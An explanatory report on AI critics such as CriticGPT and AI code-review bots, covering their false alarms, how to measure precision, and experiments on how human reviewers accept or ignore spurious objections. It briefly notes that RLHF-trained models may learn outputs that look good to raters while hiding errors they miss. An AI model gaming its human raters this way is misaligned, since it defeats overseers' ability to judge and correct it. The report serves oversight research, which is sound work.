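# False alarms from AI critics and their effect on human reviewers

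## What AI critics do and what counts as a false alarm

An AI critic is an AI model that describes possible faults in a piece of work, such as a computer program or a summary. A human reviewer then uses this critique when judging the work. A critique consists of one or more objections, each a single claim that something is wrong. Critics help reviewers notice faults they would have missed, but they also raise false alarms. A false alarm is either a spurious objection, which describes a fault that does not exist, or a trivial objection (a nitpick), which is true but too minor to affect the judgment. False alarms take time to check and may also change reviewers' verdicts.

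### Why human raters need help

Developers built critics of this sort in response to a problem in training chatbots. Chatbots are trained partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate the chatbot's answers against each other, as OpenAI described in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model, which can grade far more answers than people could read.

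All this takes advantage of the fact that judging an answer is usually faster and easier than writing a good one, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) pointed out. It becomes a problem when people can no longer judge reliably. If a rater overlooks a bug and gives the answer a high mark, the reward model learns to favor such answers, and the chatbot produces more of them. In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI warned that models may learn to give outputs that look good to people but contain errors that people systematically miss. Better chatbots make this worse in one respect, because their remaining mistakes are more subtle.

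In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) assumed that confirming a fault is easier than finding it, so a person who could not have found one alone may still recognise it once an AI critic points it out. They tested this on summaries of short texts. Labelers who saw eight model-written critiques of each summary found about 50% more flaws than labelers without help. For summaries in which a human writer had deliberately planted a subtle flaw, OpenAI reported that critiques raised the rate at which labelers spotted it from 27% to 45%. Judging a summary is not hard, though, and took people about ten minutes. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review code, a task on which the contractors who rate answers spent a median of around fifty minutes writing one critique.

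### Where critics now work

AI critics were first used for critique-assisted labelling, in which people see a critic's objections while rating answers for training. Code review has since become a much larger use. Programmers submit changes to a shared code base as "pull requests", which a colleague checks before the change goes in, and AI critics now comment on many of these requests. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, the company's own critic accounts for more than one in five code reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company by October 2025.

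Many developers report false alarms from AI code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, 93% of whom had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. Of the developers who answered questions about the quality of AI comments, 42% said they saw nitpicks at least half the time, and 35% said they saw inaccurate comments that often. These are developers' impressions at a single company, so they show how common the annoyance is but not what share of the comments were wrong.

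Fact-checking is a third use. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an assistant at Google DeepMind for people who rate the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The assistant splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, reasons about them and rates the claims. Its ratings were right for 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater working alone. The assistant can also rate a sentence as accurate, but when it wrongly rates one as inaccurate, the rating has the same effect on the reader as any other false alarm.

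### Sorting the objections to one program

In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a single critique contains different kinds of objection. The task was to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, without allowing access to anything outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program converts the path to its full form and opens the file for reading if that form starts with the text `/safedir`. If opening the file fails, the program prints an error message. CriticGPT wrote three comments on this code and a closing line.

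The comment on the directory check is a real and serious objection. A path such as `/safedir_private/passwords` also starts with `/safedir`, so the program opens a file it was supposed to protect. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a documentation page for a tool that scans code for security holes, describes the same mistake in Java and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. People miss it easily. In July 2019 a user found this check in example code meant to teach programmers how to avoid this kind of attack. One person who replied in the bug report, Launchpad's *Docs*, at first suspected a pasting error. CriticGPT also correctly pointed out that a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, could get around the check. The main remedy it proposed, comparing the paths directory by directory, would fix only the first problem unless the program also followed links to their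 targets.

In the next comment, CriticGPT objected that opening the file as read-only ignores cases where someone needs to write to it. This is true but trivial, because the task never mentioned writing. CriticGPT also warned that opening files "without a specific mode" could create vulnerabilities. Taken literally, this objection is spurious, because the program does specify read mode. One comment can thus contain two objections of different kinds, which is a good reason to count individual claims rather than comments.

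CriticGPT's remaining comment is harder to classify. It says that printing error messages can expose internal details, and that catching every type of error in one place can lead to "undefined behavior or security risks". The program does both, but in a short function that reports to the programmer's own screen, this is untidy at most. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge in their caption that CriticGPT caught a security vulnerability but overstated the severity of the other issues. The last line of the critique adds to the overstatement by saying that "these issues" must be fixed, without indicating that one matters far more than the rest. OpenAI's public announcement of CriticGPT shows the same program with only the comment on the directory check.

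An objection that exaggerates a real but minor fault is a borderline case. A study that counts only invented bugs as false alarms will treat it as correct. The sensible rule is to weigh the fault at its true importance, which makes the objection a nitpick. It may still do more damage than a nitpick presented as minor, because it misleads a reviewer who has to decide how many points to take off.

Even telling real objections from spurious ones can be hard. McAleese and colleagues also printed CriticGPT's comments on a small encryption program, with a caption stating that "at least one" of them is a hallucinated bug, but did not identify which. "Hallucinated bug" is their usual term for a spurious objection, though the form their raters filled in used "fake problem". One comment is correct that the program discards the tag that would reveal tampering with the message. The hallucinated bug is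 therefore more likely to be the other comment, which is about which of two names for a software library its makers prefer. A reviewer who does not know the library would have to look that up.

Whether an objection is trivial depends on the purpose of the work. A remark on read-only access would be a real objection if someone had asked for a text editor. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook. Pointing it out is correct but may still have negative value, because somebody has to read the remark.

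Some false alarms come from the way people set critics up. Saunders and colleagues "forced" their model to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and relied on separate scores to decide when to ask for a critique and whether to keep it. A critic that must always write something will raise false alarms about flawless work. GitHub's critic, by contrast, leaves no comment in 29% of its reviews. False alarms also come from missing context, since a critic that reads only the changed lines lacks information about what the author intended or what the rest of the project requires. About a third of the developers whom Newman and colleagues asked said that incorrect AI feedback came from a lack of such unwritten project knowledge at least half the time.

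### Why false alarms multiply as the work improves

Precision and recall describe how well a critic performs. Precision is the share of its objections that are real and worth raising, and recall is the share of the real faults that it points out. A critic that objects to everything has very high recall but very low precision, and the reverse is true of one that objects rarely and only when it is certain.

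Besides the critic itself, precision depends on the base rate, the share of the reviewed work that has a serious fault. Suppose a critic examines 1,000 answers, of which 10% are seriously flawed. For simplicity, assume it raises at most one objection per answer and every flag on a flawed answer points to the actual flaw. If the critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones, it correctly flags 80 of the 100 flawed answers and falsely flags 180 of the 900 sound ones. Only 80 of the 260 flags are right, a precision of 31%.

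Now give the same critic a worse batch, in which half the answers are flawed. It flags 400 of the 500 flawed answers and 100 of the 500 sound ones, so 400 of 500 flags are right and precision is 80%. Nothing about the critic has changed. In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of sound answers that the critic flags,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

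The table adds a batch with very few flaws.

| Flawed answers in 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Flawed answers left among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% | 2 of 794 (0.3%) |

As the reviewed work gets better, false alarms come to make up most of the flags the reviewer reads, unless the critic improves too. To return to 80% precision when 10% of the answers are flawed, without losing recall, the critic would have to cut its false flags from 180 to 20, flagging about 2% of sound answers instead of 20%. Unflagged answers also become more reliable, with one in five flawed in the bad batch but only about one in 37 in the middle one, partly because flawed answers are rarer.

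McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%, which suggests that the critic led people to real faults. Still, about three in four flags uncovered nothing that serious. The 24% figure is also an imperfect measure of precision, because the reviewers read the critiques before deciding and some may have accepted false objections.

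### Three ways false alarms could distort a review

The most obvious danger is that reviewers may accept a false objection as true. OpenAI listed among CriticGPT's limitations that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described people changing working code to satisfy AI review comments that sounded plausible but made no sense, which introduced new problems. Psychologists would class this as automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a hiring study, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that includes errors of commission (following a wrong instruction from the aid) and omission (overlooking a problem because the aid did not report it). False alarms can directly cause only errors of commission. Article 14 of the EU's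 AI Act requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias.

Reviewers might also mark sound work down without believing any particular objection. Someone who dismisses each of five complaints may still feel that the work is a bit weak, and give it a five where it deserved a six. If such errors were consistent in critique-assisted labelling, the reward model would learn them, and the chatbot would learn to avoid whatever attracts complaints, whether or not it is a fault. McAleese and colleagues raised the general worry that critics may introduce new biases into the labels, and that consistent ones could make RLHF work less well.

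The remaining danger is the opposite one, that reviewers stop paying attention. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. After many alarms that require no action, staff respond to alarms less often or more slowly. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 publications and describes how frequent false alarms reduce trust until staff disregard even alarms that signal a real medical problem. The same may be happening in code review. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that the first versions of a review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". A reviewer in the habit of ignoring AI comments would skip all of CriticGPT's comments on the file program, including the one about the directory check.

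## Counting false alarms and testing their effect on reviewers

To find out whether false alarms mislead reviewers or make them stop listening, an auditor first has to know which objections are false. The basic procedure is to collect work with known faults, run the critic on it and split each critique into single objections. People who do not know which critic wrote each objection then judge it as real, trivial or spurious. The auditor can then calculate the critic's precision and recall. In practice, it is hard to be sure what the faults are and to get two people to agree on what counts as trivial.

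### Inserting bugs on purpose

To get programs with known faults, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also sampled three critiques of each altered program from an AI critic and checked that at least one missed the bug. The researchers did not strictly enforce this last requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

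Contractors then saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also had the description of the inserted bug. For each critique, they answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Question | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the critique point out the known bug? | definitely missed | unsure | definitely included |
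| Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | misses some | unsure | mentions all |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | no | unsure | yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | no | unsure | yes |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | | very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | worst | | best |

A 7 for nitpicks means the rater is certain that the critique contains at least one. The score doesn't measure the number of nitpicks or how distracting they are, which puts long critiques at a disadvantage. Suppose each objection has a 10% chance of being spurious, independently of the others. A critique with four objections then has a 34% chance of containing at least one spurious objection, and a critique with eight has a 57% chance, although their expected precision is the same. To measure precision, an auditor has to ask raters about each objection separately.

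### Why raters disagree about nitpicks

Pairs of contractors agreed significantly more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about the other questions, such as whether it contained nitpicks. To recognise the bug, a contractor only has to check whether the critique matches the bug's description. Whether an objection is a nitpick depends on the program's purpose, which the contractor usually knows only from the request.

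Raters also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the program had no known bug, and were more consistent when it had one. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered programs, the critics did much worse, which the researchers suspected was due to this disagreement.

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota had similar trouble with code review. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), they examined 292 ChatGPT comments that matched nothing the human reviewers had written. They planned to label each comment as meaningful or not, but dropped this plan after disagreeing on nine of the first 30. Many comments were too generic for either label, such as those that amounted to "are you sure this is what you want?" and contained no claim to check. They added categories for generic comments,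 and another for comments they could not judge because they did not know the project well enough. Even then, they disagreed on about 20% of the comments before discussing them. Of the 269 comments they could judge, they found 43% meaningful, 25% not meaningful and 32% generic.

Other studies don't judge whether comments are trivial. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers pull requests that each contained one known defect, and sorted the comments into those that found the defect, other valid suggestions, and noise. Their "usefulness rate" combines the first two groups. A comment about style counts as a valid suggestion, so a critic could score highly by making only nitpicks. By this measure, 78% of one commercial tool's comments were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. Three expert developers also sorted 60 comments into these groups,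 and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

At least two people should judge each objection independently, with "generic" and "cannot tell" among the options. Reporting spurious and trivial objections separately also helps, because more checking can make the count of spurious objections more accurate, while the count of trivial ones will always depend partly on the raters' standards.

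### What inserted bugs leave out

McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to find, than bugs that raters had already caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers. The naturally occurring bugs were more typical of ChatGPT, but the comparison favours easy bugs because raters had noticed every one of them. A critic trained mostly on inserted bugs also learned not to report kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted. Its recall on inserted bugs is therefore a poor guide to its recall on natural ones.

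A more serious gap for studying false alarms is that both main test sets, and most of the training data, consisted of programs with known bugs. Such programs are well suited to measuring recall. But precision in everyday use also depends on $f$, the share of sound answers that the critic flags, which can be measured only on sound work.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured false alarms by having six AI models judge whether short Python and Java programs met their written requirements. The models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when they only had to give a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix, as a critic does.

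These figures depended heavily on whether the "correct" programs really were correct. For one benchmark, the published code defined the tests but never ran them. With the benchmarks' original labels and scoring, the explain-and-fix rate was 20.3% on the Python programs. The figure of 16.0% comes from a set that also includes Java programs and leaves out programs that were labeled correct but failed stronger tests. Farrag then looked for inputs that would break the remaining programs, especially those that models had rejected, and found defects in 79 more. With the labels corrected, the rate dropped to 5.9%. In one group of 39 newly discovered defects, models had already named 29 when they rejected the programs.

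An auditor using the earlier labels would have rated these models much lower. The models rejected about 99% of the flawed programs. If 10% of the programs were flawed, a false rejection rate of 16.0% would give a precision of 41%, and a rate of 5.9% would give 65%. The lower rate may be slightly too low, however, because Farrag searched less thoroughly for defects in programs that every model had accepted, and any faulty programs among them still count as correct acceptances.

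The same problem arises when experts list the faults in a piece of work and the auditor counts every other objection as false. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) examined an expert list of 136 issues in 50 pull requests and found that it omitted 41 concerns that at least three independent families of tools had raised. Many of those they inspected were real bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools had reported. Agreement between tools doesn't prove that an objection is real, since the tools may share misconceptions, but it is a good reason for a person to check it again. When experts instead judged 150 AI comments one by one, they found that 61% described a real issue, 23% were factually wrong, and the rest were partly accurate.

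Zhang and colleagues prefer to count a comment as useful if the developer acts on it. This lets them score hundreds of thousands of pull requests, and the resulting ranking of tools by precision broadly agrees with the experts' judgments. But a developer may ignore a true objection for lack of time. The measure also can't show whether false alarms mislead people, because an invented bug counts as useful if the developer believes it and changes the code.

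### When the reference standard is wrong

A study's reference standard is the set of answers it treats as correct. If the reference standard contains the same errors as the AI, it can hide over-reliance, which means doing worse with an aid than without it when the aid is wrong. Suppose a patient has knee arthritis, but both the AI and the reference standard classify the knee as healthy. A reviewer who spots the arthritis will be scored as wrong unless they give in to the AI.

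*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested how much the choice of reference standard matters. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI classifier and once without, 28 days apart and in random order. In the session with the AI, they recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their answer. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier disagreed with a public repository's labels on 15 of them. By those labels, it missed eight cases of disease and raised seven false alarms. One radiologist and two trainees separately graded the images without seeing the labels or the AI's predictions, then discussed the images they disagreed on. They considered 23 of the 50 too ambiguous for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

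The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the repository labels, a statistically significant gain. Measured against the panel's grades, accuracy on the 27 clear images rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Much of the difference between these results came from leaving out the ambiguous images, because the gain on the 27 clear ones was not significant by the repository labels either. The benefit was also not significant when the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the ambiguous ones as either all healthy or all diseased.

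The study also contains a small example of hidden over-reliance. On two images, the AI and the repository both missed disease that the panel found. Students ended up agreeing with the AI in 51 of the 102 decisions on these images, which counted as appropriate under the repository labels. Overall, though, students looked less reliant on the AI when judged by the panel's grades. The rate at which they agreed with a wrong AI prediction fell from 15.6% of decisions to 7.8%, partly because the AI had been right on three images that the repository had mislabeled. This rate is broader than over-reliance as defined above because it includes students who had made the same mistake before seeing the prediction. Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI and the repository shared a general bias on these images. The panel members also disagreed a good deal with each other, so their grades are only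 a second opinion.

False alarms can contaminate a reference standard in the same way. If the people who set the correct scores have read the critic's objections, any spurious objection that convinces them is counted as a real fault. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied an AI judge of teaching videos with 12 experts, who scored the videos first alone and then with the AI's scores and reasons. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. The AI's help reduced the experts' average error by 0.14 points on a five-point scale when measured against these reference scores, but by between 0.05 and 0.10 points against reference scores based only on the experts' original ratings.

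Banning critics from this process would be wasteful, given how many mislabeled programs Farrag's models exposed. A reasonable compromise is for people to record their own judgment first, then add a critic's suggested fault only if they can confirm it independently, for example with an input that makes the program fail.

### Separating the three distortions

To measure how objections affect reviewers' ratings, an experimenter has to decide at random which objections reviewers see. Even with a perfect count of false alarms, comparing ratings of work that received many objections with ratings of work that received few would be misleading, because critics object more to bad work, which deserves lower ratings.

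A suitable experiment pairs each sound piece of work with a copy that has one serious flaw inserted. Each reviewer sees only one version of each piece, with either no objection or one that is true, trivial or spurious. There are seven combinations rather than eight, because the sound version has no serious flaw for a true objection to describe. The same sentence can serve as a true objection to one version and a spurious objection to the other. For example, "The loop skips the last entry" is true of the altered program and false of the original, so any difference in how often reviewers believe it cannot come from the wording. Reviewers rate the work and list its faults, and only afterwards say whether they thought the objection was correct, since asking earlier would prompt them to check it.

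| Possible distortion | Comparison | Evidence of the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept false objections | Sound work with a spurious objection or with none | More reviewers list the nonexistent fault |
| Reviewers mark sound work down | Sound work with a trivial objection or with none | Lower ratings, although nothing important is wrong |
| Reviewers stop listening | Flawed work with a true objection, after many false alarms or few | Fewer reviewers list the real fault |

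Spurious objections can also lower ratings, but it is harder to say why. Some reviewers will believe the objection, and others may reject it but still come away with a worse impression. Those who reject it are probably more careful or more lenient than the rest, so their ratings can't be fairly compared with those of reviewers who saw no objection. It is better to add a condition in which reviewers see the objection together with proof that it is false. If they still give lower ratings than reviewers who saw no objection, mistaken belief is unlikely to be the reason.

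Researchers can also use flawed items to test whether false alarms distract reviewers. A false alarm is distracting if reviewers miss the real flaw more often when a spurious objection points elsewhere than when there is no objection. The rating alone might not reveal this, because a reviewer who believes the spurious objection may still give the work the low rating it deserves.

Testing whether reviewers stop listening to a critic requires randomising people as well as items. One group might review its first 40 items with a critic that is right in 80% of its objections, and another with a critic that is right in 30%. Both groups then get the same test items. Alternating the two critics for the same person would not work, because annoyance with one would carry over to the other.

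### Seeding live work with test items

A company can run much the same test by mixing items with known answers into its reviewers' normal queue. Dong and colleagues similarly replaced some of their AI judge's scores with wrong ones. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not about the planted errors. Of the 26 planted scores they analysed, 17 were too harsh, and experts clearly disagreed with these only 40% of the time. Few experts changed their own rating, however. They had already scored every video alone, which may have made them stick to their first answer, so this result is weak evidence of how reviewers would respond if they saw the criticism from the start.

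The best false objections for testing reviewers are ones the critic actually raised and someone has since shown to be wrong. These have the style and confidence that reviewers face every day, whereas invented objections may be too easy or too hard to see through. The test set should also cover different kinds of mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts models' reasons for rejecting correct code into groups that include unstated requirements, extreme cases that the task does not cover, imagined crashes, and complaints about speed when speed was not required.

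Seeded items should be rare enough that they barely change the usual mix of good and bad objections. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a study of students using AI writing suggestions, warns that its acceptance rates do not estimate real-world behaviour because it showed students more bad suggestions than they would normally see. The company should also keep ratings of seeded items out of its training data and never release code that someone changed because of a seeded objection.

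Hiding the critique on a random tenth of ordinary items is also useful because it measures how much the critic changes ratings overall. It cannot show how much of that change is justified, since true objections should lower ratings.

### How many items to use

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a spurious objection that lowers the rating of sound work by half a point. Each item goes to one reviewer with the objection and to a different reviewer without it. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings that different reviewers give the same item, and $\delta$ is the drop to detect, the number of items is approximately

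$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the drop. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the experts' unaided ratings of the same aspect of a video had an average standard deviation of 0.98 on a five-point scale. With $\sigma = 0.98$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the formula gives 61 items. Testing trivial objections as well requires a third reviewer for each item, for a total of 183 ratings.

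The experiment might need closer to 136 items on a seven-point scale, where ratings would probably spread out more. Detecting a quarter-point drop on the five-point scale would take 241 items. Using different items with and without objections would also require more of them, because some items are better than others. If their true quality varied as much as the reference scores in Dong and colleagues' study (standard deviation 1.22), the experiment would need 154 items in each condition.

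These figures assume that the items are separate pieces of work and that the objection has the same effect on each. One of the benchmarks Farrag examined had 533 pairs of programs but only 91 distinct tasks, so one mislabeled program could count several times. Several objections to one program are also less informative than the same number to different programs.

Testing whether false alarms make reviewers ignore the critic takes more people than counting the false alarms. Suppose 80% of reviewers list the real fault after few false alarms and 65% after many. If all answers were independent, about 136 answers in each group would be enough to detect this difference. But answers from the same reviewer tend to be similar, which multiplies the required number by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of test items per reviewer and $\rho$ is the correlation between one reviewer's answers. With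 20 items each and a correlation of 0.1, the experiment needs nearly three times as many answers, which would take about 20 reviewers in each group.

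## Do reviewers accept false objections?

Reviewers reject most false objections that are easy to recognize, but they accept some, and inexperienced reviewers accept more. In one of the most direct tests, professional translators deleted 71% to 82% of the error marks that researchers had placed on random words, and left 13% to 25% unchanged. The evidence on code review is less direct because it shows that developers keep most of what an AI critic writes, but not how much of that is false.

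### Developers who start from an AI review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. The developers averaged 11.4 years of programming experience, and all but one were working professionals. Each program had a Java and a Python version, between 75 and 528 lines long. The researchers inserted 48 issues across these 12 versions. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were bugs.

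The analysis covered 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, one in each condition, though some completed fewer. In the first condition, developers worked without AI. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked only for "a detailed code review". In the third, the researchers wrote a list of exactly the inserted issues, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told developers that an AI had produced it, to imitate a future critic that catches every important fault. Comments appeared in the developers' code editor and stayed in the final review unless developers deleted them.

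| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Researchers' complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Inserted issues reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

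Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average, but the mean counts were 7.1 issues kept out of 8.8, or 81%. The 89% is an average of the shares kept in each review, so a short AI review counts as much as a long one. For example, if one developer keeps all of 4 issues and another keeps 9 of 14, their average share is 82%, but together they kept 13 of 18, or 72%. The gap between 89% and 81% therefore suggests that developers discarded a larger share when ChatGPT's list was long.

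ChatGPT's review did not help developers find more of the inserted issues. Developers ended up with a median of 50% of them when they started from the review, the same as when they worked alone. The review already named 42% on average, so developers seem to have added few themselves. The review did not save time either, though the differences in time were not statistically significant. With only 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects on the number of issues found or the time taken.

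Developers also tended to look at the places ChatGPT had commented on. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with its help as without, but different developers commented on the same places more often. On the Java program that converts numbers, three developers without ChatGPT's review raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, compared with three issues for three developers who had the review. A company that assigns two reviewers to each change so that they notice different faults would lose part of that benefit if both started from the same AI review.

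Most of what ChatGPT added was minor. Two outside developers graded issues from 1 (need not be fixed before approval) to 3 (must be fixed). The inserted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that developers found on their own averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6. The graders agreed only weakly (0.315, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. One comment that both graded as minor described a method's logic as "sound" and then suggested explaining its conditions in comments. Final reviews averaged 28 sentences when developers started from ChatGPT's review and 16 when they worked alone, so the programmer acting on the review had much more to read.

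### Whether the developers kept false issues

These results do not prove that developers accepted false objections, because Tufano and colleagues did not sort ChatGPT's issues into real and false ones. The outside graders could rate an issue as minor, but their scale had no grade for a false one. If most of the issues were valid, developers were right to keep most of them.

The condition with the complete list gives this reply some support. Developers kept almost every issue on that list, all of which were real, but only about 81% of ChatGPT's. They believed an AI had written both, so they were not approving everything they thought came from an AI. However, ChatGPT's lists were more than twice as long and contained more minor issues. Developers may have deleted some of these because they were trivial, without noticing which of the others were false.

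How well the developers filtered depends on how many of ChatGPT's issues were real. Let $p$ be that share. If developers kept every real issue, the share of false issues they kept was

$$s = \frac{7.1/8.8 - p}{1 - p}$$

If 80% of the issues were real, developers may have kept as few as 3% of the false ones, which would be excellent filtering. If only half were real, they kept at least 61% of the false ones. Both figures are minimums because they assume developers deleted no real issues. For the same total kept, each real issue they deleted would mean they kept one more false one.

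Of the ChatGPT comments that Crupi and colleagues examined, 43% were meaningful, 25% were not meaningful and the rest were generic. If Tufano's developers saw a similar mixture, they kept at least 24% of the false issues when generic comments count as valid, but at least 66% when generic comments count as false alarms. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. It is also rough, since Crupi and colleagues used a different prompt on larger projects and examined only comments that no human reviewer had made.

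Keeping an issue also took no effort. A developer who was unsure about one could leave it for the programmer to check, which does little harm if the programmer checks it. But in critique-assisted labelling, the reviewer's judgment goes into the training data, and there may be no later check to catch a mistake.

### What CriticGPT's contractors deleted

McAleese and colleagues also gave reviewers prefilled comments. Contractors critiqued ChatGPT's programs either from scratch or by editing a critique from CriticGPT. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Those who started from CriticGPT's critique often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own. Other contractors then judged the finished critiques blind.

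Contractors who used CriticGPT covered serious problems more fully than contractors working alone. Their critiques contained nitpicks and hallucinated bugs less often than CriticGPT's own, but more often than those of unaided contractors. So they removed some of CriticGPT's false alarms and left others in. Unaided contractors may have included fewer false alarms partly because they made fewer comments.

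Deleting comments at random would also have lowered the share of critiques with a false alarm, but it would have removed real bugs too. McAleese and colleagues compared the teams of contractors and CriticGPT with versions of CriticGPT set to write shorter or longer critiques. At the same rate of spurious claims, the teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote alone. Since the contractors deleted comments more often than they added them, they probably achieved this by deleting false objections more readily than real ones.

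The contractors may have had more reason to delete comments than Tufano's developers did. They came from a pool of people who also rated critiques, under instructions to favour accurate, concise ones and avoid nitpicks, so they would have known that a doubtful comment could count against a critique.

### False error marks in translations

Companies and researchers also pay people to rate machine translations. Raters mark the wrong words, classify each error as major or minor, and in some schemes give the translation an overall score. An AI critic can mark errors first, and the rater then deletes, corrects or adds marks. This is much like reviewing code with pre-filled comments, except that a mark shows where an error is but includes no argument that it is one.

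*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested this with 21 professional translators who rated English-to-German translations. A critic based on GPT-4 marked errors first. The researchers set it to mark too many errors rather than too few, reasoning that people can delete a false mark faster than they can search a whole text. The critic alone marked 1.51 errors per passage. Raters who had its help ended up with 1.63, and raters without it marked 0.45.

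Raters deleted the critic's mark in 28% of the passages where the critic had marked exactly one error. This overstates how often they disagreed, because raters had to delete a mark and make a new one to move it. Raters made as many changes at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not gradually start approving everything.

The threefold increase in marked errors could mean that raters accepted many false marks, or that unaided raters had missed many real errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) makes the second explanation plausible. Highly skilled translators using a more thorough procedure found 90% of the errors that raters in an annual translation competition had marked, while those raters had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. Zouhar and colleagues found that scores given with the critic's help agreed better with a separate set of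 expert ratings than unaided scores did. Neither comparison shows how many of the marks that raters kept were false.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) planted false error marks in translations to measure whether reviewers would accept them. The Google study used professional translators who regularly rate translations, eight for Chinese to English and ten for English to German. In one document per language pair, the researchers chose from every passage one or two words that none of three earlier raters had marked. They labelled these words as major errors of a random type and mixed them with real marks from the rater who had found the most errors. The translators did not know who or what had made the marks.

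| What raters did with the planted false marks | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed their position, type or severity | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Left them unchanged | 12.8% | 24.8% |

Riley and colleagues had expected raters to keep almost none of the false marks. A few raters accounted for many of those that were kept. The median rater kept 8.8% in Chinese to English and 13.5% in English to German, but one English to German rater kept 78.8%. An average can hide a reviewer who approves nearly everything, so each reviewer would need to be checked individually with seeded items to find such cases.

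If code reviewers filtered as well as these translators, a critique with ten objections, four of them false, would still contain an average of 0.5 to 1 false objection after review. If the reviewers also kept all six real objections, the share of false ones would fall from 40% to between 8% and 14%. That is a large improvement, but the labels would still be noisy.

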